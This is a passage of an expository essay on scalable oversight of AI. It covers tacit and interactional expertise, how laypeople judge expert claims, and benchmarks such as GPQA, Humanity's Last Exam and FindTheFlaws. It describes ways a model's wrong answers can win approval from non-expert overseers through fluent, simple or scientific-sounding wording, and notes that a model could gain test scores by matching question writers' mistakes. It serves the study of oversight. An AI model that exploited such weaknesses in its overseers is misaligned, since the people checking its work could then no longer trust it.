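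Collins described one cause of failure decades later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The laser had a large, heavy capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. A scientist working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench. That made the wire to the upper electrode too long, and the wire's inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, stopped the laser from working. Visitors to a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode and built one too, even if they didn't understand why it mattered.

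Novices can also put too much effort into details that don't matter. One source laboratory gave others the equations for the shape of its laser's electrodes, along with the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One group found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

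Tacit knowledge does not explain all of these failures. Laboratories competed, and some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A member of the laboratory that invented the laser said that published articles never contained enough information for anyone else to build one. Collins did not claim that building the laser from written sources was impossible, and he noted a later article that gave scale drawings and part numbers. An American group trying to follow that article still began by telephoning its authors to check the measurements.

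Collins (2001) later defined tacit knowledge as knowledge that scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot, or have not yet, put into formulas, diagrams or instructions. The capacitor wire is an example of "have not yet", because a single sentence could warn everyone else once someone understood the problem. Cycling fits "cannot", at least so far, because children still have to practise even though the correct rule has been in print for decades.

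### Learning to talk like an expert

Collins spent years with physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. He could not do their calculations or help build their detectors, but he found he could discuss the physics with them. He called this interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a field without the ability to practise it. People who can do the work have contributory expertise.

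Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that someone who becomes fluent in a field through talk alone can understand the work well enough to make technical judgements as good as a practitioner's, even though talk alone cannot teach them to do it. They point out that managers of technical projects and reviewers of grant applications regularly have to judge work they don't do themselves.

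Their example is an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to build gravitational-wave detectors four kilometres long. Collins defended a dissatisfied LIGO scientist's view that the team should first do more research on noise, using its 40-metre prototype. Barish replied that the prototype had already reduced noise to the necessary level, and that making the detector a hundred times longer would provide the remaining sensitivity.

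This may sound conclusive to an outsider, but Collins asked whether the prototype had been using power recycling, which sends laser light back through the instrument to strengthen the beam. It had not, and the large detector would need it. Barish agreed that the new arrangement could add noise, though he considered this a tedious technical matter rather than a fundamental obstacle. Collins had planned to print the exchange in a book and challenge readers to work out his next question before reading on. He told them that if they could not, they understood less than his clear explanations had led them to feel.

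To test his fluency, Collins took part in an imitation game, a version of Alan Turing's test for machines. He describes it in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016). A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and a second physicist from the field each answered them. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists read both sets of answers and tried to identify Collins. Seven could not decide, and two thought he was the physicist.

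The game's conditions helped him. As Collins and Evans acknowledge, it excluded mathematical and personal questions, and the organisers edited the answers to remove obvious differences in style. The game showed that he could talk about the physics convincingly, but it did not test him on anything that required calculation.

By 2015 Collins was spending much less time with the physicists, and he tried a harder version with eight new questions. Besides Collins, the people answering were three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his research. Several groups then marked the unlabelled answers, with a maximum of 32 points per person. The average scores were:

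| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists who knew Collins's research | Marked by other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's research | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The physicists in the field rated Collins nearly as highly as they rated their colleagues, and well above everyone else. The social scientists with no special knowledge of the field gave everyone about the same score, between 17 and 20. Collins concluded that the public are "very easy to fool". Two markers and eight questions are weak evidence for this, but the pattern is plausible, because someone who cannot tell which details matter can judge an answer by little except how confident and fluent it sounds.

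Collins's own marking showed how interactional expertise fades. He marked the physicists down on a question about why a future detector should go underground, because he was sure their answers were wrong. His own answer had been right ten years earlier, but he had missed that physicists had since concluded that the main disturbance came from tiny ripples in the ground, not from changes in the air.

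Other experiments support part of the general claim. In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), Collins, Evans and colleagues report that people who have spent long enough in conversation with a group can talk like its full members, while people without that experience cannot. One test involved colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among people talking about colour.

Collins and Evans go further with their strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that, in principle, no test using language alone can distinguish a full practitioner from someone who has learned only the field's language. They admit that this is hard to test. Critics who point to a failure must show that the person had every chance to learn the language, and supporters who point to a pass must show that the person learned only from talk. Ribeiro found that people with more practical experience understood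 a field better. Collins and Evans reply that people who do more of the work also hear more talk about it, so the result does not settle which of the two helped.

### What an explanation can provide

These studies suggest that experts and novices differ in several ways. One is that novices lack some facts and definitions. A novice may not know what power recycling is, that a collision in which objects stick together uses up energy of motion, or that a long wire can stop a laser. A few sentences can supply any of these.

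Recognition takes practice. A teacher can tell students to look for "before and after" situations, but they still have to spot one in a problem about a skater or a bullet. The fourth-year student who separated springs from pulleys had presumably heard of Newton's second law many times. We can only tell whether an explanation has filled this kind of gap when the novice meets a new case that looks different. Manual skills need practice too, often alongside someone who already has them.

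Other knowledge comes from belonging to a community. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, calls this collective tacit knowledge, which Collins says belongs to a society more than to any individual. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking gamma-ray bursts to gravitational waves that he believed he had detected years before. When Collins asked physicists in the field about the paper, he found that he was the only one who had read it. They had stopped taking Weber's claims seriously. Outsiders could not have learned this from the paper, and Collins says that to them it looked like a possible Nobel prize.

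An AI system's solution can therefore be wrong even though every step looks right to the overseer. If a model solved the clay problem by conserving energy, an overseer who knew only school algebra could check each line, find no mistake and approve an answer twice too high. The model's mistake would be choosing the wrong principle before writing the first line. It could correct this in one sentence if asked whether the collision used up any energy, but the overseer needs some physics to think of that question. Explanations should help most when the overseer lacks a fact and knows roughly what to ask. They should help less when the overseer has to recognise a type of problem or judge practical work. Trials of novices in real laboratories test practical work more directly. Even after a clear explanation, overseers may be like the many readers Collins expected to follow Barish's argument but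 not to think of the question about power recycling.

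## How laypeople judge expert claims they cannot check

People who cannot assess the content of an expert's answer can still notice its technical vocabulary, how easy it is to read, how complete and confident it seems, and who wrote it. Goldman asked which clues like these a novice can reasonably use. Psychologists have tested which ones people actually use and when those clues mislead them.

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, describe the theory behind many of these experiments. People who are willing and able to examine an argument respond to how good it is. Others rely on shortcuts, such as the source's reputation or the number of arguments. In a 1981 experiment by Petty and colleagues, people heard a case for making final-year students take comprehensive exams. Some believed it came from a national commission on higher education, and others from a high-school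 class. Those with little at stake judged the case mostly by its source, while those with more at stake judged it by its arguments.

Lay overseers may badly want to get the answer right and still be unable to follow the arguments, a problem that paying them more would not solve.

### Irrelevant science in bad explanations

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether scientific wording can make a bad explanation seem better. They described 18 psychological findings, each with an explanation. The good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while the bad ones only restated it. Some of each kind also included information about the brain that explained nothing.

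One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. For example, someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people know this when only 50% do. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves. The irrelevant addition was that brain scans linked the effect to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge.

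Eighty-one novices, 22 students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience, and 48 neuroscience experts rated how satisfying the explanations were, from −3 to +3. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The brain information raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations, but not the experts'. It lowered the experts' ratings of the good explanations.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect*, repeated the test online with 430 people, from those without a high-school diploma to neuroscience professors. The irrelevant sentence again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise, but this time the researchers found no sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones.

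Expertise gave less protection against bad explanations than the original study suggests. Good explanations scored 0.89 on average and bad ones 0.20, and people with more expertise were not clearly better at telling them apart. Some experienced academics gave two or three points to explanations that only restated the finding. Väth and colleagues cite a study by Hopkins and colleagues in which experts did much better, giving good explanations 1.53 and bad ones −0.66. The evidence that experts resist irrelevant neuroscience therefore seems stronger than the evidence that they can spot an empty explanation.

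The effect on laypeople is real but small, according to a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants (cited by Väth and colleagues). It was stronger when people rated their own satisfaction than when they gave jury verdicts or judged how convincing an explanation was. A related claim, that pictures of brains make an article more credible, has not held up well in testing. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reported ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero.

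Comparing explanations side by side helps laypeople judge them, but not in every case. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, asked 255 people to choose between a good explanation and a bad one, and they usually chose well. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, the exception was when only the bad explanation mentioned neuroscience. Any reference to the brain was enough, even without jargon. People who compare a model's answers might make the same mistake if only the worse answer sounds scientific.

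In another experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, 322 people found longer explanations more satisfying, whether or not the explanations mentioned the brain. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people also prefer explanations that list more causes, or that add a name for the phenomenon without explaining it. These features make an explanation look complete, and a language model can easily add all of them to a wrong answer.

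### How simple wording makes readers overconfident

Removing the technical vocabulary creates a different problem. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which laypeople read short arguments for medical claims, written either with many technical terms or with familiar words in their place. Although the medical question was equally hard in both versions, people who read the easy one agreed more with the claim, felt more confident in their verdict and had less desire to consult an expert.

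Scharrer and other colleagues later found a similar pattern with real articles. Fradera (2017), in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*, reports that 73 people in Germany advised an imaginary friend on health claims, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Each person read two articles written for experts and two from the popular press, without knowing where they had appeared. The readers found both kinds credible, but after reading a popular article they agreed more with the claim it backed, felt they understood the issue better, and were less likely to think they needed an expert.

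The popular articles probably differed from the expert ones in more than vocabulary, so the experiment with rewritten texts is better evidence that wording is the cause. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* quotes the researchers' explanation that simplified accounts may give readers the impression of "a fairly complete picture of the issue at hand". Difficult language at least reminds readers that they do not know everything.

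Scharrer and colleagues report that telling readers a topic is complex or controversial weakens the persuasive effect of easy wording without removing it. Easy wording can even make up for an obviously unreliable source. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar, 2025) describes an experiment in which labels warned readers that fact-checkers disputed a text. Readers became more sceptical and more interested in consulting an expert, but still found the easy texts more persuasive than the difficult ones.

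Salzmann and colleagues showed 179 people animated summaries of scientific studies, either in plain language or in the language of the original abstracts. Those who watched the plain-language versions found the studies more credible and felt better able to evaluate them. Some participants first watched a video meant to counteract this bias, but it did not change how they evaluated the studies.

The effect of easy wording also depends on readers' existing beliefs. In their 2021 experiment, Scharrer and colleagues recruited students who strongly believed that humans are the main cause of climate change. Easy wording affected their judgement of texts that agreed with this belief, but not of texts that contradicted it. This finding is tentative because the experiment covered only 43 students and one topic. If it holds more widely, lay overseers should be most at risk from wrong answers that are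 simply worded and fit what they already think.

Most of these experiments measured agreement and confidence rather than accuracy. A reader who believes a simple, correct summary has learned something, even if they are now overconfident. But simplification often removes qualifications that an expert would look for. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that laypeople take scientific conclusions to be more credible and more widely applicable than experts do. Most of the laypeople in that study had degrees, often in scientific fields, so general scientific education may not be enough for an overseer to notice a missing caveat.

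Easy wording and technical wording can thus both make a text more persuasive. Salzmann and colleagues note that in some studies, readers found texts more credible when they included references and details of methods. The findings may conflict because scientific features help only when readers can still follow the text. The irrelevant sentence in Weisberg's experiments accompanied an explanation in ordinary language, whereas the technical terms in Scharrer's replaced words that readers needed to understand the argument. A plain-language answer with a few scientific details could therefore be especially convincing, though these experiments did not test this directly.

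### Overrating one's own understanding

People overestimate their understanding even of everyday objects. In 2002 Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than they had before.

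Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand mechanisms, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated this understanding more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, probably because gaps in it are harder to notice. Someone who cannot name a country's capital notices at once, but someone who has used zippers all their life may not realize they don't understand them until they try to describe how the teeth lock together.

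Access to experts can make people overestimate their own understanding even more. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* cites research in which people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher after hearing that experts fully understood it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that people may also feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. People can also grow more confident as they research a question on the web.

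One possible remedy is to have overseers explain an answer in their own words before they approve it. But Rozenblit and Keil's participants had to explain the mechanism from memory, whereas an overseer could paraphrase the model's answer from the screen. A better test would be to ask overseers what would change the answer, such as which symptom would rule out the model's diagnosis. Even overseers who recognised their ignorance might defer to the model, since feeling ignorant makes people more receptive to experts.

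### What juries do with experts who disagree

When two scientists disagree in court, jurors with no scientific training may have to decide which to believe. Cooper and colleagues studied this with 54 adults from around Princeton, New Jersey, who watched a one-hour video of a fictional trial in which a worker claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. Both sides agreed that he had been exposed to PCBs at work, so the verdict depended on whether the worker's biochemist or the company's epidemiologist was right about the cause.

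The researchers made four versions of the biochemist's testimony. He had either degrees from prestigious universities and 45 articles on cancer or a more modest record, and he used either technical or everyday language. In the simple versions he told the jurors that PCBs caused liver disease, and in the technical ones he spoke of "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the simple and technical versions conveyed equivalent information. The company's expert always had impressive credentials and used technical language.

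| Biochemist's testimony | Jurors who sided with the worker | Average estimate of the probability that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, strong credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Simple, strong credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Simple, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

Jurors found the same arguments much more convincing from the expert with better credentials, but only when the testimony was technical. When it was simple, they preferred the expert with the modest record, though this difference could easily be chance. Cooper and colleagues speculate that jurors expected a distinguished scientist to sound more complicated and reacted badly when he did not.

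The verdicts are weaker evidence than they seem. When the testimony was technical, 11 of the 12 jurors who heard the well-credentialed expert sided with that expert, compared with about 10 of the 16 who heard the less-credentialed one. Cooper and colleagues report a highly significant difference, but Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.18. The jurors' probability estimates show the pattern more clearly.

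It is also uncertain whether the jurors used credentials because they could not understand the testimony. They answered about seven of ten factual questions correctly, with no difference between the four versions. But they may have remembered what the experts said without being able to judge whether it supported the conclusion. The video also left out cross-examination and discussion among the jurors, which might help a real jury.

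Later research supports part of this picture. The US National Science Foundation, which funded the work, reported that an expert's pay and credentials both influence jurors, and do so more when testimony is complex. In *Making Science Clear in Court*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, a researcher who has studied the subject for decades concludes that jurors, judges and lawyers all judge the quality of expert evidence poorly, and that cross-examination or an opposing expert only sometimes helps jurors see the flaws. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a second AI will expose the first one's mistakes.

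*Science in the Jury Box* describes a mock trial involving mitochondrial DNA, in which jurors understood the biology moderately well, although some made errors about what it implied for the case. They understood more after deliberating, and jurors with more education did better. A review co-written by the legal scholar Valerie Hans identifies research methods, statistics and probabilities as especially hard for jurors. It recommends letting them take notes, ask questions and discuss the evidence during the trial, and giving them tutorials. People overseeing AI could be given all of these aids, but in a sandwiching experiment the experts who score the result could not give the tutorials.

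### Choosing between AI and professional advice

In the medical study by Shekar and colleagues, one group of laypeople tried to tell whether answers came from a doctor or from AI. They were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. They rated their confidence at about four on a five-point scale whether they were right or wrong.

A second group rated the answers without knowing who had written them.

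| Source of answer | Readers who called it valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Completeness (1–5) | How well readers felt they understood it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-accuracy AI | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.58 |
| Low-accuracy AI | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 4.48 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.97 |

Readers preferred the high-accuracy AI answers to the doctors' answers, and rated the low-accuracy ones about as highly as the doctors'. They also felt they understood both kinds of AI answer better than the doctors', although the answers did not differ significantly in length or on standard measures of readability. The AI answers may therefore have appealed to readers partly because they seemed easier to understand.

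The comparison between high-accuracy and low-accuracy AI answers matters more for oversight. Readers approved slightly more of the high-accuracy ones, but relying on their approval would filter out very few mistakes. Doctors had put 44% of the model's original 150 answers in the low-accuracy group. If readers approved answers at the rates in the table, then out of every 100 answers, about 53 of the 56 high-accuracy ones and 38 of the 44 low-accuracy ones would pass. Low-accuracy answers would still make up about 42% of those approved.

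Some of these "low-accuracy" answers may have been acceptable, because they included answers that most of the doctors had marked only "maybe", and because the doctors may have been biased. Three of these doctors also rated answers written by human doctors, knowing which were which, and scored the AI's answers lower. Six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference in accuracy. The two groups of raters were small and made up of different people, but the result is a reason to hide the source from experts who set reference answers. It also means laypeople were not necessarily wrong to like the AI's answers as much as the human doctors' answers.

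A third group of readers saw a label attributing the answers to a doctor, to AI, or to a doctor with AI help. Readers found the high-accuracy AI answers more trustworthy when they were labeled "doctor", but the label did not have this effect for the low-accuracy ones. Readers may therefore have noticed some difference in quality, even though their approval hardly reflected it. The AI answers came from GPT-3, and readers only imagined being the patient, so people with a real illness might respond differently to answers from a newer model.

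Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, ran similar experiments on legal advice. Three lawyers and ChatGPT answered the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law in the UK. People who did not know the source were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice (7.23 out of 9) than on the lawyers' (6.74). In a second experiment with 78 people, the difference was smaller (7.08 compared with 6.82). When people knew the source, they had no clear preference.

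Unlike the readers of medical answers, these participants could tell the sources apart slightly better than chance. Given one answer from a lawyer and one from the model, their ratings would put the two in the right order about 59% of the time. The main remaining uncertainty is whether the participants' preference was a mistake, because Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was correct.

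In one of the questions, a council had told someone building a fence to use plain timber, not coloured metal. The model's answer was to comply and consult a specialist. The lawyer said the fence did not need planning permission if it met the height rules, and that these rules did not restrict colour or material unless the property was listed or in a protected area. Both answers cited legislation. A reader with no legal training could see that they disagreed, but would have little basis for choosing between them.

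The model's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170, but the model's were harder to read on a standard measure. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge, while language models often sound overconfident. The experiments did not vary confidence or complexity separately, so they cannot show which mattered.

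### The dilemma of plain language

An overseer can ask a model to rewrite a technical answer in plain language, which makes some mistakes easier to notice and others harder. In the PCB trial, the monkeys in the expert's example had liver damage, but only the rats and mice had developed tumours. A juror who did not know that "hepatomegaly" means an enlarged liver could easily have missed this difference. The simple testimony made it easier to see, and a juror might then have asked whether PCBs cause cancer in animals more like humans.

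But the same juror might also have felt ready to decide the case. Whether tumours in rats show that a worker's cancer came from PCBs depends on the doses, differences between species and other possible causes of the disease. A juror could understand every word of the simple testimony without knowing to ask about any of these.

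## Test sets that measure the distance between experts and non-experts

Researchers must show that a gap exists between experts and non-experts before they can credit an oversight method with closing it. In a sandwiching experiment, they measure how many questions the experts, the unaided overseers and the model alone each answer correctly. The model's score should fall between the other two. If the overseers already match the experts, a good result is little evidence that the method works. If the model beats the experts, their answers are a doubtful standard for scoring it.

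All three have to answer the same questions, or a difference in difficulty between tests could be mistaken for a difference in skill. These scores are difficult to collect because experts have to take a demanding exam in their own field, and non-experts have to try just as hard at an exam they will mostly fail. GPQA includes both expert and non-expert scores and was intended for oversight experiments.

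### How GPQA's creators measured the gap

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA ("graduate-level Google-proof Q&A") in 2023. Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark* describes it as 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

In a post hosted by NYU, one of the test's creators explains how they checked the questions. After an expert wrote a question, another expert in the field tried to answer it and commented on it. The writer could then revise it once before a third expert tried it. Three skilled people from outside the field also attempted each question. They could use the web freely and were offered large bonuses for correct answers. The test cost about $120,000, not counting the creator's salary.

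Experts got 65% of the questions right and the outsiders got 34%. If people either know an answer or pick at random from four options, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%.

Descriptions of GPQA often give a second expert score, 74%. The researchers read the experts' responses and found that in a quarter of the cases where an expert disagreed with the question's writer, the expert later described a mistake of their own. Counting those answers as correct adds about 9 points to the original 65%. The 74% score is useful for estimating how many questions are sound, since an expert who admits a mistake is no longer evidence against the question. But it is less suitable as a measure of what experts can do, because they did make the mistakes, and the non-experts' score includes no such allowance.

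### Choosing questions that separate people

These scores cover all 546 questions the researchers collected. Developers now mostly test their models on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198. A question qualified for this subset only if most of the outsiders got it wrong and either both experts answered correctly or one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake.

This selection makes the gap look larger than it is, because it favours questions on which the experts were lucky and the outsiders unlucky. Suppose all the questions are equally hard, and each outsider has a 34% chance of answering any one correctly. If researchers keep only the questions that at least two of three outsiders got wrong, the outsiders' recorded accuracy falls to about 20%. Suppose also that each expert has a 65% chance on every question and admits to a quarter of their mistakes. On the questions that pass the Diamond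 rule, the experts' recorded accuracy rises to about 89%. The recorded gap grows from 31 points to 69, but new experts and outsiders answering the same questions would still score 31 points apart.

The selection rule also picks out questions that need an expert, so part of the extra gap would remain if new people took the test. Even that part isn't typical of a scientist's work, because a clever outsider could look up much of that work.

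Published comparisons often mix the full GPQA collection with its Diamond subset. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists Diamond scores of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, but these come from the full collection. The top model on that page scores 96.3%, about 31 points above the listed expert score. LabIndex gives the expert score on Diamond as 81.3%, which reduces the lead to 15 points. UK Government BEIS's *GPQA* page gives a different expert score for Diamond, 69.7%.

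### How the expert score changes the result

To calculate the share of the gap closed, researchers divide the overseers' gain from a model's help by the difference between the experts' accuracy and the overseers' unassisted accuracy. If overseers score 34% alone on the full GPQA collection and 50% with a model's help, they gain 16 points, but the share of the gap closed depends on which expert score researchers use.

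| Expert score | Size of the gap | Share closed |
|---|---|---|
| 65% (experts' actual answers) | 31 points | 52% |
| 74% (after forgiving admitted mistakes) | 40 points | 40% |
| 100% (perfect agreement with the reference answers) | 66 points | 24% |

The last row is the right comparison if "expert" means everyone who helped settle the reference answers, rather than one specialist working alone. Each choice is defensible, so two teams could report 24% and 52% for the same result.

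Small samples also add uncertainty. If the 65% came from only 100 independent answers, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 74%. The same 16-point gain would then close between 40% and 73% of the gap, even if the other two scores were exact.

Taking the unassisted score from an earlier study is even riskier. In the example of equally hard questions, the published scores for the selected set would be 20% for outsiders and 89% for experts. If a research team used these scores for comparison and gave new outsiders a useless oversight method, the new outsiders would score 34%, the same as they would without it, but the method would seem to have closed a fifth of the gap. Researchers can avoid this by measuring their own participants' unassisted accuracy on questions selected using other people's answers.

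### When the reference answer is wrong

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts invalid test questions into three kinds: those with ambiguous wording but only one accepted answer, those with a wrong reference answer, and those with faulty automatic grading, such as a program that accepts "4" but not "4.00". The audit found many reference answers that wrongly treated depreciation as a straight line. If a $10,000 machine loses 10% of its value each year, it is worth $7,290 after three years, but a straight-line calculation gives $7,000.

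Errors are harder to find in GPQA because few people can check it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. Stronger models should do better than weaker ones on a sound question, so the method flags questions where they do not. It flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions in the audit. On these, weaker models answered almost at random and stronger ones tended to agree on the same "wrong" option. The reference answer could be wrong, or the models' choice could be wrong but convincing, since GPQA's writers designed the wrong options to look plausible. Non-experts could not reliably settle such cases, so the auditors, who were in much the same position as lay overseers, treated all the GPQA answers as correct.

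Experts who rechecked Diamond for *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of test sets for oversight research, disagreed with the question writers on seven of the 198 questions. For several of these, one of the original experts had already expressed doubt. The research group Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of Diamond questions are invalid, according to LabIndex. In a post on the NYU site, Diamond's creator gives a wider range, with 74–100% of the questions sound. Two experts can agree with a question's writer for the wrong reasons, and according to the post, nobody has measured how often this happens.

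Some faulty questions still have a predictable answer. One GPQA physics question asked for the Kraus operators of a quantum state. The second expert pointed out that these operators describe a process acting on a state, not the state itself, but the first expert and a physicist who later wrote to the researchers both agreed with the writer's answer. The post concludes that once models score above the share of sound questions, further gains may come from predicting the question writers' mistakes better. In an oversight experiment, people who accepted such a model's answers would also score well by matching those mistakes.

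Wrong reference answers can distort the share of the gap closed, unless they lower everyone's score by the same proportion. Diamond included a question only if its experts agreed with the writer, so where the writer was wrong, the experts probably were too. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, ten have wrong reference answers. The experts agree with all ten and score 80, but only 70 of their answers are true. Overseers score 40 alone and 60 with a model's help, all on the other 90 questions. With help, they also give the true answer to eight of the ten, but these are marked wrong. The help appears to have closed half the gap, but the overseers went from 40 true answers to 68, compared with the experts' 70, so it closed 93%.

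Humanity's Last Exam has had much worse trouble with its answers. It contains 2,500 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, by nearly 1,000 contributors. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI led its creation, and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the questions were selected. Contributors competing for $500,000 in prizes made more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and only the roughly 13,000 questions that leading models failed went on to human reviewers.

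Filtering out questions that models answer correctly tends to concentrate errors in the test set. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong reference answers, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes those 760 questions and keeps the remaining 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 bad ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The share of questions with wrong reference answers rises from 5% to about 21%.

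Human reviewers should catch many of these, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) page says that the company removed confirmed errors from public reports before it finalized the set in April 2025. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, still found that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers. The exam's creators ran their own check and put the error rate at 18%.

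The most thorough audit is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which accepted only 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. Many of the faults were in the formatting or the worked solution, so it doesn't follow that three-quarters of the answers were wrong. But where the audit changed the question or its answer, models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, with GPT-5.2 going from 14% to 52%. Some of that rise may be circular, since the auditors used models' answers to help find faults, though experts made the final decisions.

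One of their corrections concerns speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a second model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the second model accepts a proposal when both are the same model. The reference answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that a graphics chip uses different routines for the two calculations, with slightly different results. In theory the acceptance rate is exactly 1, since identical models give every word the same probability.

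In mathematics and biology, the auditors could usually decide whether a suspect answer was right, but in engineering and the humanities, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the suspect answers remained uncertain. This may be because the auditors lacked the right specialists, a shortage that anyone running a sandwiching experiment in those fields would also face when scoring the results.

### What multiple-choice questions leave out

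In a multiple-choice test with four options, people can find the right answer by ruling out the others. The first expert who tried the Kraus operator question admitted a careless mistake and remarked that a solver could have eliminated options by checking which ones met two mathematical conditions. People overseeing a model's free-form advice can't do this, and neither can a doctor reading a patient's notes, because they don't have a list of options that is certain to include the right answer.

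Overseers also have to notice what is missing. A contract can contain only correct clauses and still lack one the client needs. Like multiple-choice tests, Humanity's Last Exam does not measure this skill. Only 24% of its questions are multiple-choice, but the rest ask for a short, exact answer, and its rules bar open-ended questions. The paper introducing the exam acknowledges that a high score would not by itself show that a model can do independent research.

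The four-option format also hides differences among people who know little. GPQA's non-experts had advanced training in other fields and scored 34%. Even if people with no scientific training understood far less, they would be unlikely to score more than nine points lower, because random guessing gets 25% on average.

Requiring experts to agree is a sensible way to get reliable reference answers, but it excludes another kind of difficult question, the kind on which good specialists disagree. These questions include many of the judgements that people would most like help overseeing.

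### Marking the errors in long solutions

A multiple-choice score also does not show whether someone rejected a wrong answer for a good reason. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) built five datasets to test this. Four cover medicine, mathematics, science and coding, and the fifth, CELS, has questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with a grammar based on formal logic. Each dataset contains long solutions, some correct and some flawed, and experts have marked where the error is or described it for most of the flawed ones.

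The science set reuses 191 of the Diamond questions. Experts wrote a flawed solution to each, aiming for errors subtle enough to fool an outsider who had a calculator and time to search the web. The medical set uses errors that language models made without being asked to.

The researchers gave models and experts two tasks: judging whether a solution was correct, and identifying the error if it was flawed. They scored the first task with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when someone approves flawed solutions or rejects correct ones. These are the results for the sets with human scores on both tasks:

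| Dataset | Judging: best model | Judging: experts | Finding the error: best model | Finding the error: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about code | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

The medical result is a reason to be careful about what "expert" means, because the experts' score comes from a single clinician. That clinician scored 0.55, not far above the 0.44 that someone would have scored by approving every solution without reading it. The reference judgements drew on several clinicians, but the annotators still considered only 222 of the 319 medical solutions reliable enough to use. In surgery, the human score came from a majority vote of three clinicians and was about as high as the best model's.

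People can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. One coding test used only arguments that gave the right verdict on a program but misdescribed what was wrong with it, so scoring verdicts alone would count all of them as successes. The best model identified the problem with the argument 40% of the time, and experts did so 26% of the time. The experts agreed with each other so little, however, that some of these cases may have no clear answer.

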